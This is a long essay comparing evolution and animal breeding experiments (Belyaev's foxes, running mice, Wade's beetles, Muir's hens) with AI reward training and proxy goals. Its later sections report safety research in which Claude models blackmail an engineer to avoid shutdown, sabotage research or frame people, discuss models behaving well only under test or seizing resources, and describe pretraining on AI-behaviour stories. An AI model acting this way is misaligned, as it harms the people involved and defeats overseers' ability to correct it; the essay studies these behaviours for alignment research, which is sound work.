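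The two sides disagree partly about what counts as reaching a concept. Both accept that genes can guide learning through simple cues. If Turner is right, selection could hardly have avoided producing proxies, whereas the commenters' view implies that it could sometimes produce an attachment to the right thing, but only through a cue that can fail in unusual surroundings.

Turner drew the comparison with AI at the outset. If a developer wants a model to value trees, nobody can write a program before training that will find the model's concept of a tree, because the concept does not exist yet. But reward training on a pretrained model begins after such concepts have formed. Gradient descent also works without anyone locating these concepts, since it calculates how changing each weight would affect the replies.

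This is an advantage over genes, but it does not guarantee that training will attach a drive to the right concept. Gradient descent follows the reward, and if two concepts lead to equally good replies, it may strengthen either. The commenter who proposed the grandchild test accepts that weights are much more closely connected to a model's concepts than genes are to human thoughts. But this connection could become less direct if future models do more of their thinking and learning while in use. "What a pretrained language model starts with" describes attempts to make models act on concepts they already have.

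### Brains that start over

Human learning also has to start over in each generation. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to the code for a learning program, a person's life to a training run, and evolution to the engineers who write the code. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.)

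As evidence that brains start with very little knowledge, Byrnes notes that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons. A reader pointed out that these figures aren't directly comparable, since 100 trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. Byrnes accepted the correction but thinks the conclusion holds even on very cautious assumptions.

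Another obstacle to evolving a desire for descendants is that genes don't pass on what a person learns. Suppose a woman 50,000 years ago worked out how food, sex and child care affected the number of her descendants, and came to care about that number. Unless she taught someone else, her discovery and her desire died with her. Her daughter inherited genes for the same reward circuits and started over with sweetness, warmth and pain. A developer, by contrast, starts reward training on a model that already has all the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

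Byrnes thought the comparison with evolution might be apt if an automated search produced a system that starts with a large store of knowledge and can keep extending it without further training. GPT-3, an early language model, was a partial example, but Byrnes did not expect that approach to lead to AGI. Developers have since taken it much further. Pessimists can point out that nobody designed or fully understands what such a search produces. But Byrnes also says that no animal begins life with such a store of knowledge. Animals' initial ignorance is one likely cause of their proxies, and the case that best fits the analogy doesn't share it.

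Another of Pope's reasons for dismissing our indifference to genetic fitness as evidence about AI is that no individual human was trained in one environment and then deployed in another. The analogy treats humans as a single system that evolution trained and then deployed this way, and whose goals diverged from fitness in the new environment. But each person learns continuously from birth, so ancestral and modern humans are the products of separate training runs on different data. We should expect them to want different things, and the difference is weak evidence about how a single trained system will behave in a new situation.

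One answer is that the innate reward circuits carried over from the old environment to the new one. Selection shaped them when sweetness was a sign of energy, and people are now born with much the same circuits into a world full of soft drinks. A new training run with an old reward circuit still produces a proxy drive. Animals can also meet new conditions after they have learned what to eat. The hummingbirds that drank erythritol had presumably lived on real sugar until then.

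Developers train new models too, and if people with similar reward circuits grow up to want different things in different surroundings, a reward scheme that worked for one model may not work for a successor that learned from other data. Pope's distinction doesn't remove this concern. But a woman who loves her children doesn't stop loving them when she hears about contraception, and the distinction does weaken the similar concern that a finished model will suddenly abandon its goals when people start using it.

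### When the cue and the goal nearly always agree

Selection can't favor a goal over a cue that always matches it. Much the same is true of AI training. Suppose a model that wants to help and a model that wants approval would give the same reply to 98 of every 100 training prompts. Only the other two prompts can favor one drive over the other. If raters correctly prefer the helpful reply to one and mistakenly prefer the approval-seeking reply to the other by the same margin, training favors neither drive overall.

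Another commenter under the 2025 post uses "pseudo-kindness" for drives that agree with kindness in training but not everywhere, such as the drive to write whatever a user would rate as kind if asked. Because many such drives fit the training data, the commenter thinks a model is unlikely to end up with kindness itself. The author answers that models predict human behavior extremely well, so they must have a detailed concept of kindness. This is a good reply to the charge that models don't understand kindness, but a model that predicts people well must also have a detailed concept of what pleases them, and training could strengthen that concept instead.

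Ambiguity alone does not produce a proxy, because the outcome also depends on how strong each motive is at the start. Those starting strengths favored the taste for sweetness in our ancestors, but they could favor the wish to help in a pretrained model.

Developers can also reduce the ambiguity on purpose. For example, they can include cases in which the honest answer annoys the customer, and make sure that raters reward that answer. Ancestral humans rarely if ever came across sweet food without energy, and nobody was there to add such cases.

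### The smallest change

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for early mammals to want nutrition itself, their genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of how healthy foods look, smell and taste, and a link from that knowledge to the animals' preferences. Connecting taste buds to an existing reward circuit was a much smaller change, though even small changes of this general kind can take many mutations, as the hummingbird's sweet receptor did.

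Gradient descent also proceeds by small steps, so the same principle should apply to AI. But the easiest change depends on the starting point. The 2025 post argues that a model given light training will tend to strengthen whatever existing part of it best accounts for the rewarded replies. A kind character can account for thousands of kind replies, so making that character more prominent may be a smaller change than teaching the model a separate habit for each situation.

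The commenter who wrote about pseudo-kindness expects the opposite, arguing that true kindness is complicated to build into any neural network and that training could find many simpler imitations first. A model might still reason carefully about kindness, but only to serve some other aim, and it would stop when that aim no longer required it.

Biology can't settle this dispute, because animals had no kind character for selection to make more prominent. The pessimist's third step is therefore convincing as an account of the past, but it is incomplete as an argument about AI. The cause of proxies that most clearly carries over to AI is that rewards often fail to separate a cue from the intended goal. To conclude that proxies will result, a pessimist also has to show that the drive toward the cue is easier to strengthen than the wish to help. Whether it is easier depends on what pretraining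 leaves in the model and how much reward training follows.

### Real friendship from a small genome

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome's limits were sometimes a help rather than a handicap. Ancestral humans benefited from looking like good friends. A complete guide to faking friendship, with instructions for when to lie and whom to betray, would not fit into a handful of genes. Genes that made people really care about their friends produced the same appearance more simply. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe.

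Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, which gives it far more room than natural selection has in the genome. Yudkowsky and Soares say it can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations. A model could therefore store many ways of sounding honest in particular conversations without caring about honesty. It can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and it can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. If this is right, direct access to every weight may lead to a worse result than working through genes, even though it looked like an advantage.

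*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a related point about empathy. The shortcut in Yudkowsky's account of empathy, using one's own brain to predict another person, works only if the two brains are alike. An AI has no toes to stub and no nerves that signal pain. It must learn about human pain as a fact about creatures unlike itself, so it can't use the shortcut in the same way.

A small genome is not enough to produce kindness. Lions have one too, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that they routinely kill the cubs of other lions. A large network also doesn't have to store a separate trick for every situation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias toward simple solutions, though a weaker one than natural selection has. They guessed that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of shallow patterns, but by August 2025 they thought newer models seemed less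 shallow. The experiment that compared a model's word choices before and after reinforcement learning suggests that training can rely heavily on what the model already has, at least for skills.

The small-genome argument also changes the risk. Friendship is a proxy drive by the earlier definition, and we are better off with it than if selection had made our ancestors pursue fitness more exactly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about direct training, a model may be less likely than an animal to end up with a rough substitute for the selection criterion. It may instead match the raters' scores very closely and be honest only where the raters can check.

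## Selective breeding as a test

Selective breeding works much like natural selection, making some inherited variants more common than others. But breeders have an intended goal, choose the selection criterion and can see how each generation turns out, whereas nobody was there to correct the result when our ancestors evolved a sweet tooth. If proxy goals appear whenever selection acts on inherited machinery, animals bred for a purpose should have them too. If they appear mainly because nobody is guiding selection, breeders should usually get the drives they want.

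### Christiano's analogy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of replies to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He considers animal breeding a better analogy and thinks it supports a much more tentative conclusion. In his view, people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have both traits, at least across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until it produced people far beyond current human abilities.

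Christiano offers little argument for this thought experiment. In the same list, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity, so he isn't predicting that all will be well.

A forum essay from January 2026 develops the comparison with dogs. Breeders decide where their animals live as well as which of them reproduce, much as developers choose a model's texts and tasks. People selected dogs for good behavior in homes and fields, so it makes little sense to fault dogs for not having as many descendants as possible. Judged by how they get along with people, dogs have turned out rather well. Many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked, and those that do are mostly ones that people bred for aggression. The essay also argues that breeders can decide what to reward, while a child's brain may reward bullying or cheating whatever the parents want.

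Breeding experiments give better evidence than dogs do, because early dog breeders left no records of what they selected for. Four such experiments differ in how closely the selection criterion matched what the breeder wanted.

| Animals | Selection criterion | What the breeder wanted | What the animals came to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | Friendly reactions to a person | Tame foxes, to study domestication | Seek human company |
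| Mice | Distance run on a wheel over two days | Active mice, to study exercise | Run faster, and work for long runs but seldom for short ones |
| Flour beetles | Number of adults in a population | A test of selection among groups | Reproduce, grow and eat one another's young at different rates |
| Hens | Laying and survival of a whole cage | Productive hens that can live in groups | Lay more eggs and rarely kill each other |

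### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk. He suspected that selection for tameness alone had produced many of the features that domestic animals share, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment from the start and led it after Belyaev died in 1985.

The founders were 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Each month a researcher offered every pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The least tame pups fled or bit, others put up with handling, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined. The team let no more than about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed, and kept contact with people brief so that the foxes would not become tame through training.

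By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the researchers, so the team added an "elite" class for them. This class included 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by the late 1990s, after more than 30 generations.

Much of the change was a loss of fear. Ordinary farm foxes start to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks old, but the tame foxes started at nine weeks or later. This gave them longer to get used to people. Pups of tame parents stayed tame when aggressive mothers raised them, so they did not simply learn tameness from their mothers.

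In 2020 Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues objected that these foxes had never been wild. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1800s, and some of the patchy coats and other supposed effects of tameness were older than the experiment. This objection seriously weakens Belyaev's theory about ears and coats. It has less effect on the result that matters here, because the foxes still became much tamer under selection. But the experiment had a favorable starting point, since about a tenth of the farm foxes already reacted to people with neither fear nor aggression. Belyaev and Trut were therefore strengthening a fairly common disposition.

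The tame foxes are also friendly outside the test. Some have lived in homes as pets, and Trut wrote that several escaped from the farm, stayed away for days, and then came back. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2005 that tame fox pups followed a person's pointing finger as well as puppies did, although nobody had selected them for this ability.

Belyaev's foxes seek people's company for its own sake, which is close to the friendliness he wanted. Nobody seems to have tested whether they also care what happens to those people. The monthly test could not select for such concern, because a fox that only enjoyed being stroked would score as well as one that cared about the researcher.

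### Mice bred to run

Swallow, Carter and Garland (1998) used a more precise criterion in *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice*. They started with 224 mice and divided the descendants into eight lines, four bred selectively and four bred at random for comparison. In every generation, each young mouse had a running wheel for six days. In the selected lines, the male and female in each family that had run farthest on days five and six bred the next generation.

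After ten generations, selected females ran 8,774 turns of the wheel a day, or almost ten kilometers, compared with 5,077 turns for unselected females. Males showed a similar increase, and the average increase for both sexes was about 75 percent. Most of the increase came from running faster. The selected mice also spent somewhat more time running, but that difference was not statistically significant.

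A standard formula in genetics predicts such gains:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *R* is how far their offspring exceed it, and *h*², the heritability, is the fraction of the parents' advantage passed on. In this experiment the chosen mice beat their littermates by 0.94 standard deviations, and *h*² was about 0.19. Each generation should therefore gain about 0.18 standard deviations, or 1.8 in ten generations. Swallow and colleagues measured a gain of nearly two.

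Reweighting stops producing gains once the useful variation is used up. A projection from the first ten generations put the limit at about generation 27, with the selected mice running almost three times as far as unselected mice. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* (Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selected lines stopped improving between generations 17 and 27, at about three times the distance of unselected mice. They have stayed at that level for more than 70 generations since.

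The founder mice already liked to run, and the breeders made that drive stronger. *A red nucleus–VTA glutamate pathway underlies exercise reward* (2022) points out that running in the wild takes a mouse to food, water and mates and away from danger. Running on a wheel does none of this, yet rodents still do it, and *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running* (2025) reports that they will press levers or poke their noses into holes to get access to a wheel. The taste for running is therefore probably a proxy drive that mice inherited. A wheel satisfies it without the benefits of running in the wild, roughly as sucralose satisfies a taste for sweetness without the calories of sugar.

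*Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity* (Rhodes, Gammie and Garland, 2005) explains that the mice were bred mainly to study how the body would adapt to more exercise, not to change what mice want. The selected mice came to run 2.7 times as far as unselected mice, but one study found that their maximum oxygen use was only 6 percent higher, and three others found no significant difference. The larger changes were in the brain. Drugs such as Ritalin, which prolong the action of dopamine, sharply reduced the selected mice's running but either had no effect on unselected mice or made them run more.

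In another experiment, researchers gave mice a wheel for six days, then blocked half of them from reaching it. About five hours later, brain regions involved in reward were far more active in the blocked mice than in those still running. In each of these regions, activity was higher in the selected lines, rose with the distance a mouse had run the day before, or both. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that the selected mice are more motivated to run. They suggest that selected and unselected mice may enjoy running equally, but that the selected mice want it more.

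The selection criterion affected which traits changed most. When other researchers bred rats for how far they could run on a treadmill before exhaustion, the rats' maximum oxygen use changed more than it did in mice bred for voluntary running distance. Selecting for voluntary distance favors mice that want to run, and their desire to run was evidently easier to increase than their physical capacity. But these mice also developed stronger bodies, and Whitehead and colleagues list larger hearts and greater endurance among the mice's traits.

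Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, expected selected mice from generation 41 to work harder than ordinary mice for a chance to run. When pressing a lever earned 90 seconds on the wheel, almost all the ordinary mice earned all 20 available runs in a session, but few of the selected mice did. When each press earned 30 minutes, almost all the mice in both groups earned all 20. The selected mice could therefore learn to press the lever, and Belke and Garland think selection may have made short runs less rewarding to them. This fits the breeding criterion, which counted distance over two whole days, but not the aim of a breeder who wanted mice eager for any chance to exercise.

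The extra activity also depends on the setting. In a familiar cage without a wheel, selected females were 3.9 times as active as the others by a measure that reflects distance traveled. But in *Open-Field Behavior of House Mice Selectively Bred for High Voluntary Wheel-Running*, Bronikowski, Carter and colleagues (2001) put 160 mice from generation 22 in an unfamiliar arena for three minutes on each of two days. The selected mice traveled no farther than the others. An older experiment bred mice for activity in a new arena, and after ten generations they ran no farther on wheels. Careau et al. (2012) caution that later work on three of the eight lines suggests some behavior in the arena may have changed.

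Thompson et al. (2018), in *High runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet taste reward*, found that breeding mice for running also weakened another drive, their attraction to sweetness.

The stronger drive to run has not clearly reduced the number of descendants the mice leave. Whitehead and colleagues kept 100 breeding pairs together for life and found no significant difference in the number of young they weaned. But they left out the wheels to protect the pups, so the pairs never had to choose between running and looking after a litter. Nobody has measured lifetime offspring in cages with wheels.

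### Beetles bred for crowded or empty jars

ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes the standard procedure for selective breeding, in which researchers breed from the individual animals that score highest or lowest on a trait and check whether the offspring's average has shifted. In 1976 Michael Wade applied the same procedure to whole populations of the red flour beetle instead of individuals.

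Each treatment had 48 beetle populations, each started with 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the adults. In one treatment he formed as many new groups of 16 as he could from the largest population, then from the next largest, until he again had 48. In another he did the same but started with the smallest. In a comparison treatment, every population supplied its own successor.

The comparison populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, because selection within each population favored beetles that did well at other beetles' expense. Even so, selection among populations had large effects within three or four rounds. At times the selected populations differed from the comparison ones by more than 200 percent.

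When Wade selected beetles for small populations, the adults in those populations took to eating eggs and larvae. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky used this result to warn against hoping that such selection would produce beetles that held back from breeding. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* replies that the method doesn't matter, since the populations did become small. Both points are fair. Selection met the criterion, and people who expected restraint were hoping for something the criterion did not require.

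Wade's own account is more complicated than the warning. His follow-up tests found changes in fertility, development time and body weight as well as cannibalism, and he thought these changes together explained only part of the difference between treatments.

Eating eggs was also an existing habit. Flinn and Campbell call cannibalism a very important influence on this species' numbers. In their tests, larvae ate 12 eggs in four days, adult females seven and adult males two. The tendency is also heritable in a closely related beetle. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes laboratory strains that had kept their high or low cannibalism rates for more than two decades without further selection. Wade therefore had plenty of variation to reweight, some of it in a behavior few people would have chosen.

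Wade measured what the beetles did, not what they were motivated to seek, so calling the result a proxy drive would go beyond the evidence. Nobody appears to have tested how the small populations would have fared with more space or different food.

### Hens bred by the cage

When egg producers kept several hens in a cage, hens sometimes pecked each other to death, and many producers trimmed the hens' beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the hen that lays the most eggs can make the pecking worse, because that hen may lay more partly by bullying the others.

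William Muir instead selected whole cages. Starting in 1982, he housed the daughters of each rooster together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. He reported in 1996 that 68 percent of the hens died within a year in the second generation and 8.8 percent in the fourth. The latter rate was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be pecked.

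Over the experiment, annual egg production per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain came from survival. Hens lived for an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, and on each day alive they laid 0.68 eggs instead of 0.52. At the old laying rate, longer survival alone would have raised production to about 181 eggs (348 × 0.52).

The criterion nearly matched the intended goal here, because a cage could score well only if its hens lived and laid eggs. The result also held up in a somewhat different setting, when researchers later put 12 hens in a cage. Most birds from a commercial strain died, compared with about a fifth of Muir's. But few of us would say that Muir's hens cared about each other. Pecking less was enough to keep a cage-mate alive, so selection would favor either a gentle hen or one that was merely less easily provoked.

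### What a dog wants from its owner

The dog argument has the same difficulty. Owners want companionship from a dog, but they also want it to take their interests into account. A dog that loves being near its owner does much of what the owner wants, so its attachment could be a proxy drive for the rest of what the owner wants. But when the owner leaves for work, the same attachment leads some devoted dogs to howl all day or scratch through the door, which the owner does not want.

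In 2020 Joshua Van Bourg, Jordan Patten and Clive Wynne tested 60 pet dogs by shutting their owners in a large box with a door light enough for a dog to move. Twenty dogs opened the box when their owners cried for help, and 16 did when their owners calmly read a magazine aloud. Many of the others may not have known how, since only 19 opened the box to get food. Over repeated trials, dogs became slower to open the box for an owner who was reading but not for one in distress. So the owner's distress seems to have mattered to the dogs, but wanting to be with the owner could explain most of the rescues.

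The January 2026 essay raises this problem itself. Superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who loved them and played with them more than we do, much as people replaced sugar with sucralose. The essay answers that nobody would breed dogs to that level in one step, so breeders would have a long time to direct the dogs' growing intelligence toward people's real interests. Developers could likewise improve a model's goals along with its abilities. The essay adds that training changes a model far more precisely than breeding changes a dog, and that models, unlike dogs, already have the relevant concepts. The section "What a pretrained language model starts with" examines this last claim.

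### Mistakes a breeder can see

The main advantage of breeding over natural selection is that people can correct faults, but someone has to notice the fault and want to fix it. Many producers could see that hens were dying, but they went on trimming beaks instead of changing what they selected for. Breeders kept selecting bulldogs and pugs for flat faces for generations because judges and buyers liked them, even though flat faces make it hard for the dogs to breathe. The fault was easy to see, but the British Kennel Club did not revise its bulldog standard to discourage it until 2009.

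Other side effects are invisible to whoever does the selecting. A staff member at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answering Christiano's point in a personal capacity, gave the example of tigers. Deer cannot easily tell orange from green, so their eyesight created no selection pressure against bright orange fur, which any human can see. Developers might likewise select a model's behavior while some trait they can't detect varies freely. The staff member added that dogs are at least familiar animals that vary in familiar ways, whereas a new AI system could differ from its developers' expectations in many more ways.

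In the same exchange, another writer objected that training tends to find simple solutions, and that developers can specify what they want with billions of examples, which dog breeders cannot do. On this view, the main question is whether developers know which examples to choose. The fox experiment supports this. Belyaev and Trut got the friendliness they tested for, but a test of concern for people would have needed situations in which friendliness and concern led to different behavior.

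All these breeders also understood the situation better than their animals did. A hen can't work out that someone is counting deaths and put off pecking until the count is over, so her behavior in the cage shows what she is like. A system that understood the test could behave well during it and stop afterward. In Christiano's thought experiment, the breeders are the smartest of the friendly people, which keeps the gap in understanding small. But they would still have to distinguish friendly people from those who had only learned to seem friendly, a problem that fox and hen breeders never faced.

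## What a pretrained language model starts with

A language model begins reward training with a great deal of information about what its developers want, unlike the hens in Muir's cages, which had no idea what he wanted from them. The model's training text includes advice columns, nursing manuals, complaints about rude clerks and, in recent years, AI companies' own descriptions of how their models should behave. The optimist's best answer to the pessimist starts from this difference.

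The answer claims that the model already has concepts of kindness, honesty and its developers' aims, and that it can already produce conduct guided by them. If an honest shop assistant in a story finds that she has overcharged a customer, a pretrained model will probably have her return the money, without ever having been rewarded for writing that. The claim about conduct matters more, because having a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it. Early humans could count their grandchildren but never evolved an overriding wish for more of them.

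Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some direct evidence that fine-tuning, which is any further training of a pretrained model, reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared individual neurons in models before and after fine-tuning. But the models they studied had learned bad behavior, such as hidden responses to a trigger, so the finding gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning will reuse the good functions.

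### How an update strengthens what was active

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* claims that fine-tuning strengthens whatever process inside the model caused the rewarded reply. The way models compute their replies makes this plausible:

1. The model reads a prompt, and some of its internal parts become active.
2. The active parts raise or lower the probability of each possible reply, through connections of different strengths.
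3. The model writes a reply, and a rater gives it a high score.
4. Gradient descent calculates, for each connection, how much a small increase would have raised the probability of that reply. If the part at the start of the connection was inactive, the answer is zero.
5. Gradient descent changes each connection in proportion to that answer.

Suppose two parts of a model affect its reply to the customer with the lost parcel. One represents concern for the customer and has activity *k*. The other is a habit of apologizing and has activity *s*. Their connections to the reply have strengths *a* and *b*, so together they push the reply's probability up by an amount that depends on:

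*a* × *k* + *b* × *s*

Raising *a* increases this sum in proportion to *k*, and raising *b* increases it in proportion to *s*. Suppose each rewarded reply adds 0.1 × *k* to *a* and 0.1 × *s* to *b*. If a bare complaint activates concern weakly (*k* = 0.1) and a habit of apologizing strongly (*s* = 1), ten rewarded replies add 0.1 to *a* and 1 to *b*. If the prompt instead begins with a conversation that presents the clerk as very kind, so that *k* is 1 and *s* is 0.2, ten rewarded replies add 1 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. The same complaint, reply and reward therefore mostly strengthen the habit of apologizing under the first prompt and concern under the second.

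These numbers are invented, and a real model has a huge number of overlapping parts, as the post's author acknowledges. The example also reveals a flaw in the claim. The increase in *a* depends on *k*, not on *a* itself, so the connection grows even if it started at zero and concern played no part in producing the reply. Gradient descent strengthens whatever was active and could have helped, whether or not it contributed to the reply. A model may represent the thought that raters will like its honest reply while writing that reply for other reasons. Rewarding the reply could connect the thought to the model's behavior for the first time.

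The author's advice to instill good motives before improving a model's abilities is based on the same claim. If a model first learns to want to help people, it will later answer mathematics questions because it wants to help, and each reward for a correct answer will strengthen that wish. The same reasoning implies that this works only while the wish is active. A model could learn to solve equations without representing the person who asked, and rewards for correct answers would then not strengthen its wish to help.

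### A test of the prompt

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three kinds of fictional dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. It might, for example, blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had a model respond to them and kept the responses in which it behaved well. Training Claude on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehavior only to 15 percent. They then repeated the procedure with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to reason carefully, act openly and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so Claude was trained only on the dilemma and the response. With the best instruction, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

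Both sets of examples showed good behavior, so something besides the final choice must explain the difference. This fits the view that the process behind a response matters. It isn't a clean test, though, because the instruction also led to more explicit reasoning about ethics in the responses. Claude may simply have learned to write such reasoning and then act in keeping with it. The post instead recommends leaving the kind context in place during training.

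The prompt evidently matters, but "ask for kindness first" is too simple a rule. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on very well-behaved responses that followed an instruction to be ruthless, and this reduced misbehavior more than asking for kindness did. If a prompt worked only by activating the trait it describes, a ruthless prompt should be the worst choice. One explanation is that good behavior is unlikely after such an instruction, so training has to strengthen something that can override it.

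All these experiments trained Claude to imitate examples. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects.

### Knowing and caring

Pessimists worry that a model could understand human values the way a con artist understands kindness. He knows what a kind person would say to a lonely widow, and he says it to get her savings.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about pretraining when they remark that nobody has to get drunk to predict a drunk. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they compare a language model to something shut in a box that must predict conversations between two aliens, each more like a jellyfish than like the thing in the box. After trillions of examples, it might predict the aliens' talk about betrayal perfectly, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why it would then mind betraying anyone.

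An optimist can reply that the predictor doesn't need to be friendly. Users deal with the character it writes, and they get most of what they wanted if that character speaks and acts as a friendly person would. A pretrained model may have no aim of its own behind its characters, unlike the con artist, whose kindness serves a separate aim. This reply is good as long as the character stays the same. But something in the model determines which character appears, and that process could work without regard to the user's interests.

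Kutasov and colleagues found signs that this is a practical problem. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it behaved much better if the AI in the scenario was called Claude than if it had another name chosen at random. The model presumably understood sabotage equally well under each name, but its conduct changed with the character it took itself to be playing. Even after further training on documents about Claude's values, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

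Training can also improve a model's results on a test without fixing the underlying problem. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, it almost stopped blackmailing people, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had different training. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, this reduced misbehavior in the test dilemmas to about 1 percent with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the conversations never put Claude itself in a dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

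In the advice experiment, the model applied what it learned from talking about other people's choices to its own. That is encouraging for optimists, but we shouldn't assume it is the normal result. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's explanation of a kind act is therefore becoming less reliable evidence of whether kindness produced it.

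### A near-copy of kindness

The commenter who warned of pseudo-kindness thinks the post's author assumes the most important point, that models already have a tendency toward real kindness for training to strengthen. The commenter adds that pseudo-kindness explains current models' unkind behavior better than a roughly kind disposition that somehow keeps failing.

The author accepts that today's models aren't aligned, but blames how developers train them. The author also thinks a near-copy of the intended goal would do less harm if developers aimed for corrigibility instead of kindness. An almost corrigible system might notice that more resources would make it more helpful, but it would leave them alone because a corrigible system doesn't seize resources. The error would stay small because the system would not pursue anything to the limit.

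The commenter doubts that this safe region is large. A system that never became smarter would be of limited use, and one that did would have to stay corrigible as its understanding changed. Human approval would not help much if people could no longer understand the proposals.

No experiment has measured the size of the region, so neither side's intuition about it is decisive.

 

### Villains in the training text

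Pretraining text depicts many murderous computers as well as kind people. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail: its safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, other training had generalized in an unexpected way, or the safety training had left a gap. They mostly favor the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of conversations in which Claude had no tools. On this account, when Claude read a company's email and faced shutdown, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. If they are right, the misconduct came from the pretrained starting point.

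The clearest evidence that this part of the starting point matters comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion words and word fragments, and varied only what the text said about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus millions of artificial news stories, textbook chapters and plot summaries, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In these additions, AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

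The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action typically helped the AI to survive, gain resources or avoid control. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect would extend to situations the documents did not cover.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents (%) | Bad choices, scenarios without (%) |
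|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for good behavior. Stories of good AIs gave it a strong preference, which carried over to scenarios the stories did not cover. Stories of bad AIs had a small effect that did not carry over.

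These questions measure which action a model predicts an AI assistant will choose. They don't directly measure what the model would do with real power, and a pessimist can fairly say that Tice and colleagues changed what their models had learned about AI characters. But the optimist's argument also relies on this knowledge, because a model that has to play an assistant will draw on it.

Larger models respond to stories too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many showed an AI in ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how it reasoned through them. The researchers don't know whether the narration mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

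Removing bad examples is less reliable. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate sample replies before they use rewards, and an earlier model often writes those replies. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced a tendency to blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini largely to the model that wrote the sample replies. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the replies removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't know which features of the samples pass on the tendency. A model can therefore start reward training with dispositions that nobody can find in its training text.

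### Whether the start lasts

A good starting point protects a model only if it survives further training. Tice and colleagues trained their four models further on the same 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about good AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model pretrained on extra stories about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away when a model has learned to represent it clearly.

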